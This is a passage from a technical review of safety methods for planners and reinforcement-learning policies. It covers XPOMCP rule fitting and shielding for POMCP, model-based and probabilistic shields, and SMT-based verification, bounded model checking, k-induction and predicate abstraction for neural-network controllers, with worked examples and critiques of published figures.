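A much simpler method should do just as well. The expert's template already requires more than 90% confidence to open a door, so one could flag every opening below 0.9 and every listen above it, without a solver, a trace or τ. The experiment shows that a method with expert knowledge beats one without it, which is worth knowing but not very surprising, but it doesn't show that fitting the rule adds anything to the expert's template.

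A better experiment would remove the 90% limit and test whether XPOMCP still finds the errors. At c = 40, XPOMCP might well fail, since only that limit kept the planner's most common mistake out of the fitted rule.

### Velocity regulation

An exact policy for velocity regulation is infeasible to compute, so Mazzi and colleagues inspected the flagged decisions by hand. At c = 90, 33 of the 3,500 steps broke the rule, and the test flagged four of them with τ = 0.1. The table shows the eight violations they list. The distances are from the 2021 paper, and the last column applies the printed collision probabilities for fast driving.

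| Belief (clear, light, heavy) | Distance | Flagged | Collision risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.335, 0.331, 0.334) | 0.353 | yes | 12.9% |
| (0.261, 0.461, 0.278) | 0.309 | yes | 12.8% |
| (0.671, 0.198, 0.131) | 0.172 | yes | 7.3% |
| (0.678, 0.228, 0.094) | 0.139 | yes | 6.8% |
| (0.775, 0.196, 0.029) | 0.041 | no | 5.1% |
| (0.832, 0.127, 0.041) | 0.035 | no | 4.8% |
| (0.853, 0.126, 0.021) | 0.011 | no | 4.3% |
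| (0.826, 0.160, 0.014) | 0.011 | no | 4.4% |

This is decent evidence for the method. The distance doesn't take collisions into account, yet it ranks these moves almost in order of risk, and all four flagged moves are riskier than any of the others. Mazzi and colleagues had no labelled errors from which to choose τ here and settled on 0.1 after looking at the distances. There is a wide gap in the distances between 0.041 and 0.139, and any τ inside it flags the same four moves, so choosing τ this way is less of a worry than it would normally be.

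Distance and risk don't always agree. A hypothetical fast move at (0.55, 0.43, 0.02) has a collision risk of 6.8%, the same as the fourth move in the table, but its distance is only about 0.02 because the belief almost satisfies p₂ ≤ 0.013. The two measures agree well for the recorded moves because the robot's sensor rarely produces a belief that puts much probability on light obstruction and hardly any on heavy obstruction.

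The 2023 paper reprints the same eight distances next to a different fitted rule, one without the third alternative. The distances can't belong to that rule, because the nearest belief it admits to (0.832, 0.127, 0.041) is 0.070 away, twice the printed distance. The mistake is harmless, since the same four distances are above 0.1 after recalculating all eight, but the move at this belief now ranks above the one at (0.775, 0.196, 0.029).

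### Rocksample and battery

Changing c has little effect in rocksample because the standard implementation of POMCP already steers the search towards promising actions. Mazzi and colleagues instead reduced the number of particles, and with it the number of simulations per decision, from 2^18 to 2^11. Eleven rocks that can each be valuable or worthless have 2^11 (2,048) possible configurations, so this is the minimum number of particles for representing the belief.

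The fits in the 2023 paper keep u, the belief required to sample a rock, at or above the hard limit of 0.8. Mazzi's thesis also has fits without the limit, apparently to the same traces, since the top three rows are identical. A sample is unsafe if the robot took it with a belief below u, and a check is unnecessary if the robot's belief was already above u.

| Particles | u with limit | Unsafe samples | Unnecessary checks | u without limit | Unsafe samples | Unnecessary checks |
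|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^18 | 0.835 | 0 | 1 | 0.835 | 0 | 1 |
| 2^17 | 0.818 | 0 | 4 | 0.818 | 0 | 4 |
| 2^16 | 0.827 | 0 | 3 | 0.827 | 0 | 3 |
| 2^15 | 0.800 | 0 | 7 | 0.79 | 0 | 8 |
| 2^14 | 0.801 | 15 | 0 | 0.797 | 5 | 2 |
| 2^13 | 0.800 | 35 | 1 | 0.708 | 7 | 7 |
| 2^12 | 0.800 | 135 | 0 | 0.620 | 58 | 5 |
| 2^11 | 0.801 | 237 | 1 | 0.627 | 70 | 39 |

With the limit, the number of unsafe samples rises from 0 to 237 as the number of simulations falls. This result is sensible but mostly due to the expert, because from 2^15 particles downwards the rule amounts to "don't sample below 80%", and counting violations of that doesn't require a solver. Without the limit, the solver lowers u to 0.627 for the weakest planner, and 167 of its 237 unsafe samples become acceptable. With 2^14 particles, lowering u from 0.801 to 0.797 removes ten of the fifteen unsafe samples, so most of them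 missed the limit by less than half a percentage point.

The name "unnecessary check" is also questionable. The rule applies only when the robot is on a rock, where its sensor is always right. With the printed rewards, sampling a rock at a belief of 0.85 has an expected reward of 10 · 0.85 − 100 · 0.15, or −6.5. Checking it first and sampling only if it is valuable takes one extra step but has an expected reward of 8.5. If these are checks of the rock under the robot, they are some of the best decisions in the trace, and the rule counts them as violations because the expert's template did not allow for them.

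The thesis also has a rocksample rule with no violations. It states that the robot checks a rock only when its distance from the rock is between v₁ and v₂ and its belief that the rock is valuable is between w₁ and w₂, and the solver finds all four bounds. For 2^18 particles, the solver returned distances from 0 to 12.7 and beliefs from 0.025 to 0.946. Because this is an "only when" rule, the solver can satisfy every step by widening the bounds to include every recorded check, so no check could have been unexpected. A companion rule for moving north or south is harder to satisfy because it requires an uncollected rock in that direction with a belief of at least q, where q can't be below u. It also had no violations, and Mazzi concludes from this that the robot doesn't move closer to a rock just to get a better reading.

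In the battery problem the robot pays 5 to recharge, loses 100 if it runs out of charge between stations, and gains 100 at the goal. A reading of the battery is one unit too high 5% of the time and one unit too low another 5%. Mazzi and colleagues ran 100 runs for each of three settings of c:

| c | Anomalies | Runs in which the battery ran out |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 322 | 11 |

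The anomalies rise with the failures, as they should. But 122 of the 322 anomalies in the last row came from a robot recharging twice or more at the same station. That wastes money but endangers nobody, so a total that combines it with skipped recharges is a poor measure of safety. An expert would want the two kinds listed separately, as in the rocksample table.

The distance test also works less well for beliefs over more states. In velocity regulation, 1,000 random beliefs over three difficulties cover the possibilities fairly densely. A battery belief covers eleven charge levels, from 0 to 10. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of its level and divides the rest between the two neighbouring levels. Among 1,000 beliefs drawn uniformly over all eleven levels, the nearest is typically more than 0.4 away. With τ = 0.1, the test would then flag every violation, however slight. One could compare a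 single number that the rule depends on, such as the chance of reaching the next station, rather than the full belief.

### A standard that drifts with the policy

XPOMCP checks a policy against a rule fitted to that same policy, so a worse policy can produce a worse rule. In velocity regulation, for example, the required belief that a segment is clear fell from 0.911 at c = 103 to 0.828 at c = 50.

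How much this matters becomes clear if one measures the four flagged moves from the c = 90 trace against the rules from the best and worst planners. These distances are to the exact nearest belief:

| Belief | Distance under the c = 103 rule | Distance under the c = 50 rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0.335, 0.331, 0.334) | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| (0.261, 0.461, 0.278) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| (0.671, 0.198, 0.131) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
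| (0.678, 0.228, 0.094) | 0.16 | 0.03 |

With τ = 0.1, the c = 103 rule flags all four and the c = 50 rule flags two. If a robot drives recklessly often enough, some of its reckless decisions look normal and are not flagged.

The drift didn't hide the overall trend. Mazzi and colleagues counted 2, 4, 51 and 171 anomalies as c fell from 103 to 90, 70 and 50, while the number of failed runs out of 100 rose from 0 to 1, 9 and 31. But the 171 anomalies were counted against a much more lenient rule than the 2 were, so the table understates how much worse the last planner is. Someone with only the c = 50 trace also couldn't tell from the fitted rule that a competent planner requires 91%.

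In rocksample without the hard limit, the drift is even larger, from 0.835 to about 0.62. In the battery problem there is almost none. Drift therefore depends on the problem and on how common the mistakes are, and it is hard to predict. A hard limit prevents it if the expert knows where to set the limit. If a trusted version of the planner exists, engineers can instead fit the rule to its traces and check every other version against that rule. This would be easy when checking whether an update has made a robot less careful, because the engineers already have the old version.

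### Later work and missing comparisons

All of these detection results date from 2021 to 2023 and come from the group that developed XPOMCP. The group's later methods would not remove the drift. *Active Generation of Logical Rules for POMCP Shielding* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2022) presents an active version of XPOMCP that still takes its data from the policy under test, so a bad policy would still pull the thresholds towards its own behaviour. Mazzi and colleagues' 2023 inductive method should reduce the drift somewhat because it leaves out runs with below-average reward, though a bad planner's above-average runs can still be bad.

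The most useful missing comparison is with the expert's own limits, without any fitting, on a problem where those limits don't already determine the answer. Testing the method on a different planner would also help. Meli, Castellini and Farinelli (2024) mention DESPOT alongside POMCP as a planner that can handle large problems, and XPOMCP only needs a record of beliefs and actions, so the same templates could be fitted to DESPOT's traces. DESPOT's mistakes would at least differ from those that a badly set constant or too few simulations cause in POMCP.

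## Using fitted rules to block decisions at run time

The test for unexpected decisions requires only a belief, an action and the fitted rule, so a program can run it before the robot acts as well as afterwards. Mazzi and colleagues use it to build a shield, a filter that removes forbidden actions before the policy selects from the rest.

### The procedure

Before each real move, the shield goes through the available actions and keeps an action if any of these conditions holds:

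1. The shield has no rule for the action.
2. The current belief satisfies the action's rule.
3. The belief breaks the rule but lies at a Hellinger distance of less than τ from at least one of 1,000 random beliefs that satisfy it.

If no action is left, the shield returns a default safe action that the designer chose in advance, such as listening in Tiger. Otherwise, POMCP searches as usual among the remaining actions. The belief changes only when a real observation arrives, so the shield runs once per move and adds negligible time.

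A shield like this can only remove actions. The rule for driving fast is written with "exactly when", but the shield enforces only the "only when" part, because it cannot make a slow robot speed up on a clear path. In Tiger, every action has a rule, so removing some actions can force the agent to take another.

Mazzi and colleagues write that, in the battery problem, their shield forces the robot to recharge when its chance of reaching the next station is too low. The printed procedure can't do this with their template, which has a rule only for recharging. Moving on would always be legal, so the shield could only prevent needless recharges. To force a recharge, the shield needs a rule against leaving a station with too little charge. Their program presumably had something equivalent, since they credit its results to robots no longer running out of battery.

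### Why the shield covers only the first move

POMCP begins each simulation by drawing one particle and treating it as the true state. Within a simulation, the segment is therefore either clear or obstructed, and there is no belief to compare with the rule. The full belief is available at the start of the search, so Mazzi and colleagues apply the shield only to the first simulated move.

This has a cost. POMCP may choose a legal move because it leads to a good plan, when the shield will block the later steps of that plan. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, measured the effect in the same planner with a different kind of shield. Their shield looks only at the belief support, which is the set of states with non-zero probability. It allows an action only if the agent can still be certain of reaching its goal without ever entering an unsafe state. They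 compared a shield on the first move with one that also checks every simulated move:

| Problem | Unsafe states, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, first move only | Return, whole search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel, 6 × 6 grid | 20.4 | 861 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel, 9 × 9 grid | 40.0 | 742 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12 × 12 grid | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample, 8 × 8 grid | 0.5 | 1,013 | 407 | 1,092 |
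| Rocksample, 9 × 9 grid | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

Both shields reduced the number of unsafe states to zero in every row. But on the 9 × 9 refuel grid, where the reward is 1,000 for reaching the goal and −1 for most moves, a robot with a return of −260 probably moved around safely but rarely reached the goal.

Checking the whole search is easier with supports than with XPOMCP's rules. Simulations leave particles at each point they pass through in the search tree. A single unsafe particle makes a support unsafe, and adding more particles can't change that. But a rule such as "at least 91% sure that the segment is clear" requires a reliable percentage, which can't be estimated from a few particles.

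### What the shields achieved

For each setting, Mazzi and colleagues recorded a trace from the faulty planner without a shield, fitted a rule to that trace, and ran the same planner again with the rule as a shield and τ = 0.10.

| Problem | Setting | Return without shield | Return with shield | Relative gain | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | c = 110 | 3.70 | 3.70 | 0% | 0 |
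| | c = 85 | 3.60 | 3.70 | 3% | 4 |
| | c = 60 | 3.27 | 3.70 | 13% | 113 |
| | c = 40 | −4.17 | 3.70 | 189% | 647 |
| Velocity regulation | c = 103 | 24.72 | 26.05 | 5% | 7 |
| | c = 90 | 18.03 | 22.68 | 26% | 12 |
| | c = 70 | 4.94 | 8.97 | 81% | 51 |
| | c = 50 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 137% | 171 |
| Rocksample | 2^14 particles | 13.01 | 13.14 | 1% | 15 |
| | 2^13 particles | 12.32 | 12.39 | 0.6% | 35 |
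| | 2^12 particles | 10.21 | 11.98 | 17% | 135 |
| | 2^11 particles | 8.83 | 10.25 | 16% | 237 |
| Battery | c = 60 | 46.79 | 48.82 | 4% | 6 |
| | c = 20 | 34.49 | 43.04 | 25% | 22 |
| | c = 5 | 30.29 | 42.52 | 40% | 155 |

(For 2^13 particles the paper prints a gain of 0.05%, which doesn't match its own returns.)

In Tiger, the shielded planner earned the optimal return at every setting because the shield allows only one action at each belief the agent reaches. With the thresholds fitted at c = 40, opening a door is illegal at beliefs of 0.50 and 0.85, so the agent has to listen. At 0.970, listening is 0.16 away from its own rule and therefore illegal, so the agent has to open the likelier door. A planner that picked actions at random would also have earned 3.70 behind this shield. Tiger therefore tests the rule without any contribution from the planner. MAX-SMT, with help from the expert's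 90% limit, recovered the optimal policy from a trace in which nearly a quarter of the decisions were wrong.

The results for velocity regulation are harder to judge. The gains at the top three settings, from 5% to 81%, are statistically significant. The largest percentage gain, 137% at c = 50, is not significant, and it is large because the return without the shield was close to zero. The shield added 0.95 there, less than the 1.33 it added at c = 103. Measured against a correctly set planner without a shield, the shield recovered about 70% of the lost return at c = 90, 20% at c = 70 and 4% at c = 50. Mazzi and colleagues explain that at c = 50 the planner also made many mistakes at low and medium speed, such as driving slowly along a clear path, and the shield has no rule for those speeds.

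Some of the gain at c = 90 is probably luck. Over 100 runs, the shield added 465 points by changing 12 decisions, or about 39 points per decision. The printed collision table gives an expected penalty of only 25 even for a fast move through a heavily obstructed segment. Alternatively, the simulator may have produced higher expected penalties than the table implies.

The velocity results also can't be evidence for the 5% risk limit in the 2023 rule. They exactly match those in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, including the running times, so the later paper most likely reprints the earlier experiment. That 2021 shield used a different template and had no risk limit.

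In rocksample, the shield's gains are significant only with 2^12 and 2^11 particles. The shield saves computing time, since 2^11 particles with the shield give about the same reward as 2^12 without it (10.25 against 10.21) in 2.4 seconds instead of 4.1. However, the fitted threshold at these settings is the same as the expert's limit of 80%, so the gains are due to the expert's choice of limit.

The Battery results are the best evidence that fitting itself is useful. The template had no safety limit on the threshold, yet fitting to the worst planner's trace gave almost the same threshold as fitting to the well-tuned planner's. With that threshold, the shield at c = 5 recovered about three quarters of the lost return.

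### What the tolerance costs

The 2021 paper justifies the tolerance τ by approximation error, as in the offline test, and by the fact that a trace never covers every belief. In its example, a rule allows high speed when the risk of collision is below 5%. The shield must reject high speed at a risk of 40%, but it could accept it at 5.2%.

The trouble is that τ measures distance between beliefs, and a small distance can hide a sizeable change in risk. The following arithmetic is a check on the published figures and doesn't appear in either paper. The fitted rule for velocity regulation admits the belief (0.91, 0, 0.09), where a fast move has a 4.8% risk of collision. Now take a robot with the belief (0.815, 0, 0.185). The distance between the two is

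√(1 − √(0.815 · 0.91) − √(0.185 · 0.09)) = √(1 − 0.8612 − 0.1290) ≈ 0.099

This is just under 0.10, so the shield can let the robot drive fast. Driving fast here has a risk of 0.028 · 0.815 + 0.25 · 0.185, or 6.9%, although Mazzi and colleagues say the shield keeps the risk below the limit at run time. This problem is in addition to the flaw in the template, which admits some beliefs with a risk of 11%. The shield allows this move only if one of its 1,000 random beliefs is close enough, so one shield can allow the move while another built from the same rule blocks it.

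In Tiger, the planner's most common mistake is to open a door at a belief of 0.85. With the same tolerance, a shield with an unfitted opening threshold of 0.90 would allow this, because 0.85 is only 0.054 away from 0.90. The fitted threshold of 0.966 is far enough from 0.85 to block it. Fitting helped here, though the 0.90 threshold would also have blocked the mistake with a smaller τ.

In rocksample, the tolerance seems to have no effect. At each setting, the shield changed exactly as many decisions as there were unsafe samples in the unshielded trace, so the tolerance apparently exempted none of them. This is probably because the tolerance check compares beliefs over all the rocks together, and random beliefs over 2,048 configurations are hardly ever close to the robot's own.

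Putting the tolerance on the risk itself would be simpler. An expert who can accept a 5.2% risk could set that as the limit and have the shield compute the risk of each proposed move directly. If the expert wants to keep τ for other reasons, the shield can check the risk limit separately and apply it without exception.

### Shields built from a model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a safety specification in temporal logic and a rough model of how the environment can behave. They do not use any recorded decisions to build it.

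One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. Their program combines the specification and the model into a game with 602 states, in which the environment picks the next observation and the controller picks the next action. The program then computes the states from which the controller can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that lead to such states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres before the valve can be closed again. For XPOMCP's battery template, an expert had to work out this kind of forecast by hand.

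Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the policy never violates the specification, provided that the model covers everything the real environment can do. The shield always leaves at least one action, so it needs no default. It removes an action only if, according to the model, the action could lead to a violation that no later choice would prevent. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy works, so the shield can be used on a neural network during and after training. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside is that the shield needs a model.

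A guarantee that excludes every possible violation doesn't suit problems where some risk is unavoidable. The velocity-regulation robot can receive either sensor reading at any difficulty, so it can never rule out heavy obstruction. A shield that allowed no risk of collision would keep the robot slow for the whole path, and a similar shield in Tiger would never let the agent open a door. Mazzi and colleagues make this point about earlier work on belief supports, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) likewise argues for probabilistic guarantees over a limited number of steps.

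Such a shield can also take a long time to compute. Sheng and colleagues hit their one-hour limit on a refuel problem with only 1,081 states. Splitting the model into smaller parts let them handle 1.2 million states, but it can make the shield stricter than necessary. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also combines smaller shields, because the number of possible supports grows exponentially with the number of observations that fit several states.

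*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a shield that allows some risk but still has a proven guarantee. The method assumes that engineers know how the system moves but have to estimate its perception error rates from labelled data. It puts a confidence interval around each error rate and tracks a set of beliefs that includes every belief consistent with those intervals. The shield allows an action only if the probability that it is safe meets a chosen threshold under every belief in the set. The version with the guarantee doesn't scale to the paper's largest models, and a faster, sampling-based version lacks the guarantee.

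| Shield | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| XPOMCP | a trace and an expert's template; for risk limits, the risk of each action in each state | each move satisfies the fitted rule or is within τ of it, unless the default action applies |
| Alshiekh and colleagues | a temporal-logic specification and a model that covers all possible behaviour | no violation, ever |
| Sheng and colleagues | a full POMDP model, goal states and unsafe states | the agent reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states with probability 1, if the particles miss no relevant state |
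| Scarbro and Mangal | the system's dynamics and labelled perception data | a minimum probability of safety over a limited number of steps, with high confidence in the estimated error rates |

XPOMCP's risk limit applies to one move at a time. A robot that took a risk of just under 5% on each of the 35 moves in a run could have up to an 83% chance of at least one collision. Mazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint differs from methods that bound the risk over a whole sequence of states.

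XPOMCP has the advantage of requiring much less. POMCP already has a simulator, and an expert can write a template for the one action that causes concern without modelling the rest of the problem. But a risk limit such as the one for velocity regulation already uses the simulator's collision probabilities, from which an engineer can calculate a safe threshold directly. The trace then only shows how much more cautious the planner usually is than the limit requires.

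## Checking every input of a neural-network policy

A neural network's weights determine its output for every possible input, so before engineers deploy the network, they can use an SMT solver to search all of those inputs at once for one on which it breaks a rule. By contrast, XPOMCP fits its rules to decisions that a planner has already made, and a shield checks each new decision only when it arises.

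Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define the query for a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs Y. The policy breaks the rule exactly when

there is an x in X for which f(x) is in Y

The expert's rule defines both sets. "When an obstacle is close" describes X, and "don't drive forward" describes Y. As before, an unsatisfiable query means that the rule holds for every input in X.

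A plot of the network's decisions, like any other set of tests, leaves the inputs between its points unchecked. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) has an example from aircraft collision avoidance, where a network replaces a large table of advice to pilots. The network seemed to give the same advice throughout one region of a plot, and the researchers used a verification tool to check whether it did.

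### From a network to constraints

The weighted sums in a network are already linear. The function that replaces negative values with zero, called ReLU, needs one either-or statement. For h = ReLU(x), the statement is

(x ≥ 0 and h = x) or (x < 0 and h = 0)

Both sides are linear, so the whole network becomes a list of linear constraints with one case split for each ReLU neuron.

Take an invented robot that measures its distance d to an obstacle and its speed v, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Its network has two hidden neurons:

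h₁ = ReLU(2d − v)

h₂ = ReLU(v − d)

forward = h₁

brake = h₂ + 0.2

The robot takes the action with the higher score and brakes if the scores are equal. The expert's rule is "brake when d ≤ 0.2". In SMT-LIB, the search for a violation reads:

```
(declare-const d Real)
(declare-const v Real)
(define-fun relu ((x Real)) Real (ite (>= x 0) x 0))
(define-fun forward () Real (relu (- (* 2 d) v)))
(define-fun brake () Real (+ (relu (- v d)) 0.2))
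(assert (and (>= d 0) (<= d 1) (>= v 0) (<= v 1)))
(assert (<= d 0.2))
(assert (> forward brake))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

Here "ite" means "if, then, else". Two neurons give four cases, which are few enough to work through by hand:

| Neurons with x ≥ 0 | Inputs | forward | brake | Can forward win when d ≤ 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | v < d | 2d − v | 0.2 | yes, if v < 2d − 0.2 |
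| h₁ and h₂ | d ≤ v ≤ 2d | 2d − v | v − d + 0.2 | no |
| h₂ only | v > 2d | 0 | v − d + 0.2 | no |
| neither | none | – | – | no |

In the second row, the policy chooses forward if 3d − 2v > 0.2. Since v is at least d, that requires d > 0.2, which the rule's condition excludes. Only the first row allows a violation, and the solver returns d = 0.2 and v = 0. For this input, forward scores 0.4 and brake scores 0.2, so the robot drives towards the obstacle.

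If we add the condition v ≥ 0.3, it contradicts the first row, which requires v < d ≤ 0.2. The other rows already had no violations. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, so the rule holds for every input with d ≤ 0.2 and v ≥ 0.3.

This second result doesn't need the case splits. If d is at most 0.2 and v is at least 0.3, then 2d − v is at most 0.1, so forward scores at most 0.1. Also, v − d is at least 0.1, so brake scores at least 0.3. Many current verification tools work mainly with bounds like these. On the original query, the bounds are too loose to show which action scores higher, since they put forward between 0 and 0.4 and brake between 0.2 and 1.2. A tool then has to divide the inputs into smaller regions and compute the bounds for each.

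(Marzari and colleagues' printed definition for bound-based tools counts a policy as violating the rule only if all of its possible outputs are forbidden. By that definition this robot would pass, despite the counterexample. To prove a rule with bounds, a tool has to show that *none* of the possible outputs is forbidden.)

Bounds also reduce the number of cases an SMT solver must check, which can double with each additional neuron. With v ≥ 0.3, the input to h₂ is always positive, so the solver can skip the case split for that neuron.

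### Is the policy wrong, or the rule?

The robot in the counterexample is standing still, and braking at a standstill achieves nothing, so the expert might add v > 0 to limit the rule to moving robots. The query is still satisfiable with this condition. For example, at d = 0.2 and v = 0.1, forward scores 0.3 and brake scores 0.2.

The violations fill a triangle with corners at (d, v) = (0.1, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.2), which covers 5% of the inputs the rule applies to. The condition v ≥ 0.3 removes the whole triangle, including cases where the robot is moving slowly, which the expert's excuse doesn't cover. Enough extra conditions will make any query unsatisfiable, so each condition needs its own justification, for example that the robot's motor cannot run at speeds between 0 and 0.3.

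A single counterexample would not have revealed the triangle. Marzari and colleagues describe a newer group of methods that compute the full set of violating inputs, exactly or approximately, so engineers can see where and how widely a policy fails.

Whether driving forward is dangerous depends on what the robot does next, which even the full triangle doesn't show. To find out, we need a model of how the robot moves. Suppose driving forward raises its speed by 0.1, braking lowers it by 0.1 but not below zero, and the robot then moves by 0.4 times its new speed. From d = 0.2 and v = 0, it drives forward twice, brakes twice and stops at a distance of 0.04, so the decision that broke the rule did no harm.

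Compare a robot that starts at rest at a distance of 0.9:

| Decision | Distance | Speed | forward | brake | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.80 | 0.20 | forward |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.20 | forward |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.2 | 1.36 | 0.20 | forward |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.20 | forward |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | forward |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | brake |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.46 | brake |
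| 8 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.48 | brake |

After the eighth decision the distance would be −0.06, which means the robot would have crashed. It obeyed the rule throughout, because it braked both times it was within 0.2 of the obstacle, but by then it was going too fast to stop.

Both the policy and the rule are flawed. The policy accelerates for too long, and the rule can't detect this because it takes speed into account only once the robot is already close. The expert wanted a robot that never crashes, which is a requirement on sequences of decisions.

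### Unrolling several decisions

The most direct way to check a sequence of decisions is bounded model checking, which writes the whole sequence into one formula. The formula contains a set of variables for the state at each step, a copy of the network for each decision, and a model of the environment that connects each state to the next. The solver then looks for a starting state from which the robot reaches an unsafe state within k steps.

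For the invented robot, the formula for eight decisions from rest is satisfiable, and d = 0.9 is one solution. If the engineers had checked only seven decisions, they would have found no violation. If the model is right, a violation found at any bound is conclusive, but finding none rules out violations only within the steps checked. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes falsification, which looks for violations but offers no guarantee if it finds none, from verification, which aims to prove that a policy meets its specification. For a system that can run indefinitely, unrolling alone usually amounts to falsification.

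Both kinds of result also depend on the model of the environment. If the model leaves out something that can happen, such as a slippery floor, the solver may miss a crash.

### Proving a property for runs of any length

Induction can cover runs of unlimited length with a formula of limited size. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) gives the two queries for k-induction. The first checks that the property holds for the first k steps from the robot's starting states. The second checks that if the property has held for k steps in a row, starting from any state, it also holds at the next step. If neither query finds a violation, the property holds forever.

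The invented robot has a simple example with k = 1. Once it has stopped less than 0.1 from the obstacle, it never moves again. At v = 0 and d < 0.1, forward scores 2d, which is less than brake's score of 0.2. The robot therefore brakes, which leaves its speed and distance unchanged, so the same argument applies at the next step and one copy of the network is enough to cover an endless run.

Induction can also fail to prove a true property, because the solver may return a sequence that starts in a state the robot never reaches, like the Tiger belief of 0.92. The engineer can increase k or add a constraint that excludes the unreachable states.

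Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied k-induction to Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora receives three measurements for each of its last ten decisions, so it has 30 inputs. It has one hidden layer of 48 ReLU neurons and a single output, which is positive to raise the sending rate and negative to lower it.

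Under their rules, Aurora should eventually raise its rate if network conditions stay excellent and eventually lower it if they stay poor. To prove the first rule, their tool, whiRL 2.0, uses Marabou, an SMT solver for neural networks, to search for k consecutive decisions in which conditions are excellent and Aurora never raises its rate. If no such sequence exists, Aurora must raise its rate at least once in every k consecutive decisions made under excellent conditions.

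The tool proved the rule for excellent conditions within seconds, with k = 2. The proof for poor conditions needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. Both proofs cover runs of any length.

They also assume very little about the internet. A run can start from any history of measurements, and each new input is the previous one with the oldest measurements removed and new ones added. The only other assumption is that conditions stay excellent or poor, as the rule requires. Amir and colleagues didn't have to model how much other traffic there is or how it responds to Aurora. Checking most robots requires a more detailed model, because whether they crash depends on how they move.

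A stricter rule was false because Aurora sometimes lowers its rate for a step under excellent conditions, as an earlier version of the tool had found. The team therefore searched for the largest possible decrease by repeatedly checking with the solver whether a given decrease could occur, halving the remaining range each time. This bounded the bad behaviour within seconds. The same search would show that the invented robot's rule holds from a speed of 0.2 upwards, so the condition v ≥ 0.3 was stricter than necessary.

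They then trained several copies of Aurora until each earned about the same average reward as the original, and searched for poor conditions in which a copy fails to lower its sending rate. They varied the ratio between the sending rate and the arrival rate. Some copies failed only if the highest recent ratio was at least twice the lowest. Whether the others failed depended on the size of the ratios rather than the proportion between them. This difference was not visible in the copies' training rewards.

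### Grouping states with predicates

Unrolling and k-induction with larger k both put several copies of the network into one formula. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) avoids this by grouping the possible states according to predicates, which are simple statements that are true or false of each state, such as x = 7 or x ≤ y. States for which the same predicates are true belong to the same group.

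For two groups of states A and B and an action, the solver looks for a state in A where the policy chooses the action and the action leads to a state in B. This query contains only one copy of the network. Repeating the query produces a map of the possible moves between groups. Every run of the policy follows a route on this map, so if no route leads from the starting states to an unsafe group, the policy is safe for runs of any length.

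A route to an unsafe group doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, because the map can join a move that enters a group at one state to a move that leaves it from another. Suppose the invented robot records distance and speed in whole hundredths, and one group contains all states with d ≤ 20 and v < 30. A route may enter this group at d = 5 and v = 0 and leave it by driving forward. The map allows this because the robot drives forward from d = 20 and v = 0, which is in the same group. But at d = 5 and v = 0 the robot brakes, so no real run follows this route.

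In the 2022 method, people had to supply the predicates. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated this step in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). Their program starts without any predicates and looks for a route to an unsafe state. If it finds one, it checks whether the actions could produce that sequence of states under any policy, then runs the network along the sequence to see whether it chooses those actions. If it does, the policy is unsafe. If the network chooses a different action at some state, the program adds predicates that separate this state from the one where the network did choose the required action. In the example, the new predicate would be d < 20. The program also adds predicates for what this condition implies at earlier steps of the route, then redraws the map and tries again. Because the number of states is finite, the program will find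 either a proof of safety or a real unsafe run if it has enough time.

The program was tested on 27 networks for stacking blocks, solving sliding-tile puzzles and delivering packages. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In the block problems, for example, a state was unsafe if too many blocks were on the table. With a limit of 12 hours per network and its better way of choosing predicates, the program proved 14 policies safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided, all with 32 or 64 neurons per layer.

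nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker that the team used for comparison, also found unsafe runs for all six unsafe policies, sometimes much faster, but it did not prove a single policy safe. None of the unsafe runs was longer than four steps, which may explain why nuXmv could find them. On this evidence, unrolling is often enough to find a fault, and the main benefit of predicate abstraction is that it can prove there isn't one.

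The proofs require an exact model of the problem, in which every variable is an integer with lower and upper bounds and every action changes the variables by a linear formula. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists the need for such a model and for access to the network's weights among the limitations of the 2022 method. It also notes that most of the method's optimisations work only for ReLU networks.

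Another limit of the 2023 program is that it ignores how likely an action is to fail. Some actions in these problems can fail at random, and the program assumes that they may fail every time. This is sensible if failures must never lead to an unsafe state, but it would be useless for the velocity-regulation robot, for the same reason that a shield allowing no risk would be.

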